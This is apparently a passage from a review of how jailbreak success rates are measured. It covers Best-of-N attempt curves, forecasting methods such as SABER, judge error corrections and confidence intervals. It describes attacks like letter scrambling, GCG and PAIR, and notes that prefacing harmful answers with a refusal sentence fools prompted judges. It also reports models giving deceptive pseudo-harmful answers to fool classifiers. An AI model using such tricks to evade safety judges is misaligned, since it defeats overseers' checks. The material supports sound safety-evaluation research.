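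The 83% figure is poor evidence of how dangerous Llama 2 is, because the two studies used different judges, a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and many of the 160 requests are not clearly harmful. (In the original study, the model complied with 31% of the requests on the first attempt.) The figure is much better evidence that a jailbreak with 50 attempts needs to beat a plain request with 50 attempts before researchers credit its wording for its success.

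Nguyen and colleagues make the same recommendation after their own test of repeated plain requests, in which the stricter judge counted half of the requests as successes. One author estimated about 42% from an informal reading. They leave open how much of the increase comes from harmful behaviour that safety training had only made rare, and how much from incoherent answers that a judge wrongly counts as successes.

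Readers can seldom correct a bad comparison of attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Without a record of every attempt, nobody can work out what the rate would have been with a different number of attempts.

### Goals of unequal difficulty

For a single goal, ASR@N is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent. A test has many goals, and their success probabilities differ. The ASR@N for the test is the average of this expression over the goals:

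ASR@N = 1 − average of (1 − *p*)^*N*.

When goals differ in difficulty, putting the average *p* into the formula for a single goal overestimates the success rate for more than one attempt. Some goals are so easy that extra attempts at them add nothing, while attempts at the hard goals keep failing.

A tester who has made *M* attempts at every goal can calculate the whole curve up to *M* without any further testing. If *k* of the *M* attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them contains at least one success is

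1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*),

where C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* items from *M*. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, for example, the goal's ASR@10 is about 19%.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this formula on tests with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. One of its comparisons shows how badly a rate for single attempts can mislead. It tested two defences against the same attack on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model: a self-check, in which the model examines a request before answering, and a separate filter that screens requests. The self-check let through 23 attempts (0.2%) and the filter roughly 440 (4.4%), about 19 times as many. But the successes against the filter were concentrated on 10 goals, while those against the self-check were spread over 12. The gap of two goals could easily be chance, but the self-check's large advantage disappears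 when goals are counted instead of attempts.

The formula holds only if the attempts differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that one attack in an early version of their tests sent an identical request every time to a model running at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred attempts were in effect one attempt repeated, and any differences between the responses came from the computing system. Reading the responses did not reveal the problem, because each was a genuine answer from the model. Zhang and colleagues now recommend reporting the number of distinct responses among the *N*.

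As *N* grows, the curve depends more and more on the hardest goals. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Earlier researchers had attacked several well-known models thousands of times with random variations of 159 harmful requests. For most of the models, the shortfall from complete success shrank roughly as a power of the number of attempts, which is slower than (1 − *p*)^*N*, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the shortfall for each request did shrink exponentially, and that only the average across requests followed a power law.

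After *N* attempts, an attacker has probably achieved any goal whose success probability is well above 1/*N*, and the goals that remain mostly have probabilities below that. As *N* grows, the curve therefore shows how many goals there are at each level of difficulty. If the share of goals with a success probability below *x* shrinks in proportion to *x*^α as *x* approaches zero, the share not yet achieved after *N* attempts shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−α). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the hard goals are distributed in this way. Llama 3 8B was the exception in the data. Attackers achieved every goal within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard goals, and the share not yet achieved shrank faster than any power law.

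### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Making 1,000 attempts at every goal takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SABER, for forecasting the result from a smaller test. It applies to Best-of-N attacks, in which the attacker makes *N* independent attempts and needs only one to work.

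SABER assumes that the success probabilities of the goals follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

*p*^(α − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(β − 1),

and its mean is α / (α + β). The parameter α controls how many goals lie close to zero. If it is below 1, the density climbs steeply towards zero, which means there are many very hard goals. The parameter β plays the same role at the other end.

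Under this assumption, the share of goals still standing after *N* attempts is a product of *N* fractions:

1 − ASR@N = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *N* − 1)/(α + β + *N* − 1).

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. For large *N* the product is close to a power law,

1 − ASR@N ≈ *c* × *N*^(−α), with *c* = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

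Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation. The first fraction is 4/4.4, or 0.909, so ASR@1 is 9%. If the first attempt at a goal fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.4/5.4, or 7.4%. After 99 failures, the hundredth attempt has a 0.4% chance of success. The chance falls because goals that have resisted more attempts tend to be harder, not because the attempts get worse.

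| Attempts per goal | ASR if every goal has a 9% chance | ASR under Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 96% |

Under the Beta distribution, about a quarter of the goals remain unachieved after 100 attempts. With each further tenfold increase in attempts, the attacker achieves about 60% of the remaining goals. Someone who knew only the 9% success rate and assumed all goals were equally hard would expect the attacker to achieve practically all of them within the first 100 attempts.

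To estimate α and β, a tester makes perhaps 100 attempts at each goal and counts the successes. Feng and colleagues then use a beta-binomial fit, which finds the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely and allows for the luck in each count. Using each goal's observed success rate as its true probability would be simpler, but it would be inaccurate for hard goals. A goal with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and the tester would then estimate its probability as zero. Yet 1,000 attempts at the same goal would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success.

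The version of SABER that worked best in most of their tests, the *anchored estimator*, starts from the rate measured at *n* attempts and uses the fit only for the slope:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

In the example, 26.4% of goals remain unachieved after 100 attempts. With α = 0.4, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies that share by 0.1^0.4, or 0.398. This leaves 10.5% of goals unachieved, so the forecast for ASR@1,000 is 89.5%, almost the same as the exact value.

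Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 goals from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They used all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per goal, which gave them a reliable ASR@1,000 to check the forecasts against. They then forecast ASR@1,000 from 100 of the 10,000 attempts, drawn at random.

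The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 points, but the errors listed for the 12 combinations average 1.66, in line with the abstract.) The largest error was 6.05 points, a forecast of 82.5% where the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency. In a safety test, underestimating is worse than overestimating because it makes a model look more robust than it is.

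Their data also show that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. With one attempt per goal against GPT-4.1-mini, a language model trained to write jailbreaks beat random scrambling of the letters and capitals. By 15 attempts, scrambling was ahead. At 1,000 attempts, scrambling had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained attacker, according to the same judge.

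The fitted distributions show why. The trained attacker had an α of 0.16, with its goals split between easy and nearly impossible, so more attempts gained it little once it had achieved the easy ones. Scrambling, with an α of 0.37, was weaker on a typical first attempt but had fewer nearly impossible goals. Anyone comparing the strength of two attacks or two defences therefore has to state the number of attempts.

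The anchored forecast's confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in α. It is calculated as if the measured ASR@n were exact and the Beta distribution were correct. Nine of the 12 combinations passed a statistical check of that distribution, but with 159 goals such a check would detect only fairly large departures from it.

### Goals that never yield

A Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, however small, so the curve must approach 100% as attempts increase. But some goals may have no chance, perhaps because a filter blocks every variation. Feng and colleagues extend the model to this case by giving a fixed share of goals a success probability of exactly zero, so the curve levels off below 100%.

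Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this extension on the self-check defence, and it failed. On three models, the attacker had achieved 67%, 22% and 15% of the goals in 100 attempts, but the fitted curve gave 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% for the same number. For 1,000 attempts it predicted 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all lower than the rates already measured at 100. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a single Beta curve could not represent a mixture of goals the attacker achieves on nearly every attempt and goals it rarely achieves. They drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts.

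This does not refute SABER itself, because Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve by matching averages, a cruder method than Feng and colleagues use, and did not anchor it. Anchoring would have forced the curve through the measured rate at 100 attempts, but this would only have hidden the misfit at that point. The slope beyond it would still have come from a distribution that did not match the data.

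More careful fitting cannot fully solve the problem, because a hundred failed attempts at a hard goal are compatible with a success probability of zero and also with one of 0.1%. If a third of the goals were never achieved in testing and each has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at each will achieve about 63% of them, and one who makes 10,000 will achieve practically all. If their chance is zero, the attacker will achieve none. The test data would look much the same in both cases, so the forecast depends on the shape the tester chose for the distribution.

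Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues instead for a *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the success probability follows a bell curve. It contains fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution does, so the number of surviving goals falls faster and faster as attempts increase, rather than following a fixed power law. Biroli tested this on two Qwen models with 400 harmful requests, making random changes to the numbers that represent each request inside the model. An attacker would need access to the model's internals to do this, although Biroli found the same structure with scrambled letters. The exponent, which would be constant under a power law, rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 within the first thousand.

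Biroli then used tests with up to 100 variations per request to forecast the share of goals that attacks would still fail to achieve after up to 10,000 variations. The log-normal forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. Forecasts from a Beta distribution were wrong by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller model and almost 2 on the larger one. If there are fewer very hard goals than a Beta distribution implies, that would also produce underestimates like those Feng and colleagues reported, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

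The practical difference can be slight. On the smaller model, the log-normal and Beta forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only after fewer than one goal in 1,000 remained unachieved, so both would put the success rate above 99.9%. The choice matters more for a model that resists attacks well, because many goals have not been achieved when the test ends.

Biroli also points out a limit that applies to every such curve. In a test with 400 goals, once attackers have probably achieved all but the hardest, the rest of the curve describes that goal alone and drops exponentially, as the curve for any single goal does. Other researchers had reported that attacks switch to exponential growth after enough attempts. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of goals in the tests and found that the switch came later when the test had more goals. The switch was at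 about 100 attempts on the smaller model with a lenient judge, and beyond 10,000 with a strict one.

Testing more goals can therefore help more than making more attempts at each. Feng and colleagues simulated a test with 10,000 attempts in total, using Beta(0.4, 4) as the true distribution. They estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 goals. However, this advice holds only if the Beta distribution is right, and 10 attempts per goal can't reveal much about whether it is.

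### A curve in place of a rate

When an attacker makes repeated independent attempts, the measured curve of ASR@N is better than any single rate. It contains ASR@1 and every other value up to the number of attempts made, so readers can pick the value that matches their threat model. Plotting two attacks or two defences together also shows where they swap rank. A tester who has already made the attempts and kept the records can plot the curve without further testing. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such curves and warn against reducing them to a single indicator.

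A success rate for more attempts than were measured is a forecast. Feng and colleagues showed that extrapolating to ten times as many attempts can be accurate to within a few percentage points on two models and three attacks. They did not test the most strongly defended models, where results from Zhang and colleagues suggest the method may be least reliable. A report should state the distribution that the forecast assumes and, ideally, the result under a second one. If a Beta and a log-normal distribution fit the first 100 attempts equally well but give different forecasts for the next 900, the difference is a rough measure of the uncertainty.

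The curve also describes only an attacker who keeps trying the same goals. A developer with millions of users may care more about whether anyone, anywhere, will get a particular kind of dangerous answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance that at least one of *n* different queries succeeds:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

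Here the result depends mostly on the riskiest queries, whereas ASR@N at large *N* depends on the hardest goals. The two measures can differ widely. Under Beta(0.4, 4), an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each goal achieves 74% of the goals, but an attacker who makes one attempt at each of 100 different goals has a 99.99% chance of achieving at least one.

After testing 900 queries, Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst query among 90,000 would be. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but it may be enough to tell a developer whether a failure is likely during deployment. The attackers in their tests did not adapt to the model's answers.

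The Best-of-N curves have the same restriction. The probabilities can be multiplied because every attempt comes from one fixed procedure, and Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that improve their prompts step by step. The forecasts therefore cover more attempts by the same attacker and set no upper limit on what a cleverer one could do. On GPT-4.1-mini, a quarter of the goals would have looked safe after 1,000 attempts by the trained attacker, but random scrambling of letters achieved most of them.

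## How much do errors in judging success change the rate?

Every attack success rate, including every point on an ASR@N curve, is calculated from a judge's verdicts. If the judge calls harmless responses harmful or misses harmful ones, the rate will be wrong no matter how many attempts the tester makes.

### What each kind of judge counts as success

Human labels are the usual reference for checking other judges, although people are slow and expensive and don't always agree. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful, so a partial answer full of caveats was a success for the attacker.

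A keyword rule can count a refusal as a success. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), someone asks a model for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warns parents about the danger. It uses none of the listed refusal phrases, so the rule records a successful jailbreak.

A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples solely to judge whether an attack succeeded. The classifier released with HarmBench checks whether a response is an instance of the harmful behaviour being tested.

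A prompted model is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions, and the instructions vary a lot. JailbreakBench uses a single overall verdict, while JailbreakRadar also counts incomplete or fictionalised help as a success. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and scores other responses on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

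*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges, all but the HarmBench classifier running on the same underlying model. On 400 human-labelled responses, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES's developers built that set, but JADES also ranked first on a set from another team.

The second set contained 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had marked 73 as successes. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes. These figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. The errors partly cancelled out, so the judge's labels would have given a success rate of 26% when the true rate was 22%.

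The measured success rate also depends on which model does the judging. Davis and colleagues used a simple yes-or-no prompt with three small models as judges, and the rate for one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. The judging model also guided the attack, so each figure comes from a separate run, and part of the gap may reflect differences in the attacks.

### From error rates to a wrong success rate

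Let *a* be the true success rate. A judge flags some share of the real successes, called the true positive rate (TPR) or recall. It also wrongly flags some share of the failures, called the false positive rate (FPR). Real successes make up a share *a* of the responses and failures make up 1 − *a*, so on average the judge reports

ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, a judge with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.10 correctly flags 17% of all responses and wrongly flags 8%, so the reported rate is 25%. If the attack succeeds only 2% of the time, the same judge correctly flags 1.7% and wrongly flags 9.8%, so the reported rate is 11.5%, almost six times the true rate.

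| True success rate | Average reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 11.5% |
| 4% | 13% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% |

This judge overstates rates below 40% and understates rates above it. It also multiplies every real difference between rates by TPR − FPR, here 0.75. A safeguard that halves the true success rate from 4% to 2% would appear to cut it only from 13% to 11.5%.

### Why the correction is unstable at low rates

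Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. In the example, the correction gives (0.115 − 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.02, which is the true rate of 2%.

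However, the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled responses. With 200 labelled failures, an estimate of the FPR near 10% has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the estimate happens to be 8%, the corrected rate is 4.5%, but if it happens to be 12%, the corrected rate is −0.7%, which is impossible. The same errors matter much less when the reported rate is 25%, since the corrected rate is then 22% or 18%. Reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take about 3,600 labelled failures.

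A poor judge magnifies errors in the reported rate because the correction formula divides by TPR − FPR. If that difference is only 0.05, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking and reporting the difference before trusting any corrected figure.

Some researchers use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are real successes. This corrects for false positives but not for missed successes. Precision also depends on how common real successes are. The judge in the example has a precision of 68% when the true rate is 20%, but only 15% when it is 2%. A tester who measured precision at the 20% rate and applied it at the 2% rate would correct the reported 11.5% to 7.8%, almost four times the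 true rate. Lee and colleagues show that corrections of this type become biased whenever the true rate differs between the labelled sample and the test.

### Equally safe systems with different scores

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still bias the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true success rate of 0.50 and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. For this to happen, the judge must flag 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. It therefore misses more real successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

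Real judges can make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges, one based on rules and the other on GPT-4, often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but, according to the study, rarely did so with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks. An attack that adds a string of odd characters to a request may draw garbled responses, which some judges count as successes.

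Correcting both systems with the same error rates doesn't solve this, and it can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology exam questions. One judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, correcting with shared error rates ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. The models were answering exam questions rather than jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

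### Two audits against human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by majority vote among three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small open-weight chat models given a short grading prompt. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the responses were harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall.

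| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier caught nearly all the harm but wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. The prompted models mostly missed harm. Multiplying by precision brings the classifier's 53% down to 44%, close to the true rate, but it would also lower Qwen2.5-7B's 8%, which is already too low. Gao did not tune the prompts, and all three models are far less capable than the best current ones, so their recall is weak evidence about stronger judges.

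Gao also added harmless text around responses that the judges had correctly flagged. A single sentence of refusal in front of the harmful answer changed between 39% and 88% of the prompted models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. A model that apologises before it complies could therefore look much safer than it is. (The trick also misled a human labeller twice in Gao's follow-up check.)

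Schwinn and colleagues ran a larger audit with 6,642 human labels. They attacked four open-weight models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B, with 100 HarmBench requests. They used five attacks:

- plain requests, sent repeatedly
- GCG, which searches for characters to append to the request
- a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request
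- Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request

They then compared four judges with the human labels: the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. They used 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%, and many of the results were close to that. On plain requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and reached 58% for the larger Gemma model.

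This is hard to reconcile with the same classifier's 90% accuracy in Gao's audit and 88% in Mu's. The difference is probably largely due to how Schwinn and colleagues chose the responses. They labelled only those that a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, because most of the others were plain refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. That judge had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the audit. Suppose a test produces 9,000 obvious refusals, which a judge always classifies correctly, and 1,000 difficult responses, of which it classifies 55% correctly. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, although it is close to chance on the difficult responses. The audit provides evidence about the judges' accuracy on difficult responses, but it can't establish their accuracy over a whole test. It also contains none of the harmful responses that the StrongREJECT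 judge missed.

The paper also gives inconsistent totals. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but those counts are 21.6% and 78.4% of the total. The percentages appear to be swapped, since the paper also says that labels become rarer from 1 to 5. If the counts are right, almost four in five of the responses that the StrongREJECT judge flagged were harmless.

The audit's finding about attack rankings is better supported, because measuring precision requires only labels on flagged responses. In the comparison that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before they multiplied by precision and the lowest afterwards. This correction is crude because it multiplies a share of goals by a precision measured on single responses, although a goal with several flagged responses has several chances of containing a real success. The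 reversal is good evidence that false positives inflated Best-of-N's lead, but not that Best-of-N is the weakest attack.

### False successes add up over many attempts

Best-of-N is especially exposed to false positives because it makes so many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless response with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false success in *N* attempts is

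1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would be excellent by current standards. But if an attacker makes 100 attempts at a goal and never achieves it, that judge still has a 9.5% chance of recording at least one false success. The chance rises to 63% after 1,000 attempts and to nearly 100% after 10,000. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point with a 1% error rate, which produces a false success on about 39.5% of goals within 50 attempts.

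To keep the chance of at least one false positive below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless response in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 60,000 labelled harmless responses with no false positives, far more than either audit had.

Such errors also distort the measured ASR@N curve. With this judge, a goal that no attempt can achieve still appears to succeed on 0.1% of attempts, so the curve keeps climbing towards 100% as N grows. A forecast fitted to these verdicts would count the judge's mistakes as successful attacks.

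The formula overstates the problem if the judge's errors are concentrated on a few goals, because fewer goals are then falsely counted as successes. But an attack that uses the judge's verdicts as feedback may learn to produce the responses that the judge gets wrong. Schwinn and colleagues found no clear rise in human-rated harm over the course of the attacks they tracked, although their filtering may have hidden one by removing most of the early refusals.

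### Answers that comply but don't help

Even a judge that always recognises compliance can overstate the danger, because a compliant answer may be useless. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to rate compliance rather than technical accuracy, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. They cite earlier studies by Mei and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues that found a large share of apparent jailbreaks contained invented or practically useless instructions.

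Some wrong answers may be deliberate. Schwinn and colleagues also cite work by Panfilov and colleagues on models that respond to harmful requests with deceptive content that sounds dangerous enough to fool safety classifiers. A judge that checks for compliance counts such a response as a successful attack, even though the attacker has received nothing that works.

Whether these cases are errors depends on the success criterion. A developer who wants to know whether safety training makes a model refuse may reasonably count any attempt to comply as a success. Someone estimating how much a model would help a criminal should count only answers that work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a harassing message does harm through its text alone, whereas help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and usable to do harm. A test that covers both needs more than one criterion, and for technical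 requests it may also need experts to judge the answers. If ordinary labellers can't tell working instructions from plausible nonsense, correcting a judge to match their labels won't fix the mistake.

### Which remedies work

Testers could replace a single judge with a panel, but this helps much less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families a set of language-inference questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another. The models tended to make the same mistakes. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r* between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

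*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The correlation between judges on the main dataset was 0.39, so nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli did not test jailbreaks, but Schwinn and colleagues also found requests on which their judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

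Asking one judge several times is a weaker version of the same idea. A prompted model may give different verdicts on the same response if its temperature is above zero. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a success only when every repeated verdict is "harmful". This filters out chance errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. It also lowers recall. If a judge flags a real success with probability 0.85 each time, independently, all five of five verdicts will be "harmful" only 44% of the time.

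Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes and they are spread evenly, ten flagged responses have a 92% chance of including at least one. They are not spread evenly, though. For a goal that the attacker never achieves, all ten are false. A tester could instead require a minimum number before counting a goal. In the example with 1,000 attempts and a 0.1% error rate, requiring three flagged responses cuts the chance of a false success from 63% to 8%, but it also discards goals that the attacker really achieved once or twice. (Schwinn and colleagues also suggest testing only on requests that are easier to judge.)

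None of these methods can measure how often the judge is wrong, so testers still need human labels. The labels should cover both flagged and unflagged responses, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. A tester can then apply the full correction and account for the uncertainty in the error rates. However, it may be better to use the labels to estimate the success rate directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbots. For all seven, scoring a sample of responses by hand would have given a less variable estimate than using the same number of labels to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, correcting the judge gave the less variable estimate.

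When successes are rare, it may be better for people to read every flagged response. Suppose the same judge grades 1,000 responses, of which 20 (2%) are real successes. It flags about 115 responses, including 17 of the real successes. A person who reads all 115 can report 17 confirmed successes, or 1.7%, without estimating the false positive rate. The other three successes are among the 885 unflagged responses, and a random sample of 100 of those would probably contain none of them. The confirmed figure is therefore a lower bound on the success rate in that test, if the reader makes no mistakes. If the test allows many attempts per goal, the reader can move on to the next goal after confirming one success.

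## What can an error bar on a success rate cover?

Even with a perfect judge, repeating a test with new goals and new responses will give a somewhat different success rate. A *confidence interval* expresses this sampling error as a range around the measured rate. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate, which is the rate they would get from an unlimited supply of goals drawn in the same way.

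### Small samples and rates near zero

The textbook interval for a rate *r* measured over *n* independent attempts is

*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

An error bar based on the normal curve relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows that curve. The approximation is unreliable when there are few attempts or the rate is near zero. For example, the interval starts below zero after 1 success in 100 attempts, and it shrinks to a single point after no successes.

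Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the *bootstrap* also contained it less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples, with replacement, from the test's own results and measures how much the rate varies between them. If all 100 attempts failed, every new sample contains 100 failures, so the interval has zero width. The technical report *Cortex* (2026) warns that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

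Two other intervals avoid this problem. The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate *p* that is compatible with the measured one, given the spread that *p* itself would produce. Its ends are the two solutions of

(*r* − *p*)² = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

The *Clopper–Pearson* interval, also called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities with no approximation. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the true success rate at which a tester would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing as few successes as they did.

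| Successes in 100 attempts | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 12 | 5.6% to 18.4% | 7.0% to 19.8% | 6.4% to 20.0% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact one is usually wider than it needs to be. But the exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, which may be worth the extra width in a safety test.

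A tester who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side. After no successes in 100 attempts, this lowers the limit from 3.6% to 3.0%, and for *n* attempts the limit is roughly 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this limit to AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still refuse all 520 requests 59% of the time.

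These limits assume independent attempts, so a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, as Kaur argues. Suppose ten experts each make 100 attempts and every attempt fails. Treating these as 1,000 independent attempts gives an upper limit of 0.37% on the chance that an attempt succeeds. But there are only ten campaigns, so the upper limit on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 31%.

### Repeated attempts at the same goal

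Even attempts that don't learn from each other carry overlapping information if they share a goal, because an easy goal yields many successes and a hard one yields few. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ (rho). At ρ = 0, attempts at the same goal are no more alike than attempts at different goals. At ρ = 1, each goal either always succeeds or never does. With *m* attempts per goal, the variance of the overall rate grows by the *design effect*,

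1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

For 50 goals with 20 attempts each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to 149 independent ones. If 10% of the attempts succeed, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points instead of the 1.9 that the textbook formula gives. More attempts at the same 50 goals would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 167 independent attempts. Spreading the same 1,000 attempts over 500 goals, with two attempts each, would be equivalent to 769.

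This concerns the share of attempts that succeed. ASR@20 has one verdict per goal, so its interval should use a sample size of 50.

Published intervals often ignore the problem. *The Great Pretender* bases its Wilson intervals on 5,000 results, from 1,000 prompts run with five random seeds each. If ρ were 0.3 there, the intervals should be about 48% wider. In a case Kaur describes, readers lack the data to make this adjustment. The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts, but the developers had sampled five responses per prompt. The exact interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. Nobody outside the company can calculate the share of harmful responses, because the card does not give their number.

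The simplest remedy is to calculate the success rate for each goal and treat those 50 rates as the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this when a model answers each question several times, and recommends *clustered standard errors* when questions come in related groups. A standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and a 95% margin is about twice as large. On one reading-comprehension test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

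Goals can be related too, for example when a tester writes ten variants of one request. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on maths problems generated from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from just ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates vary. Using an estimate of ρ from earlier results brought coverage close to 95%. The same correction failed for the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, with coverage as low as 76%. That score has the same form as ASR@16, so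 a correction that works for single attempts may not work for ASR@N.

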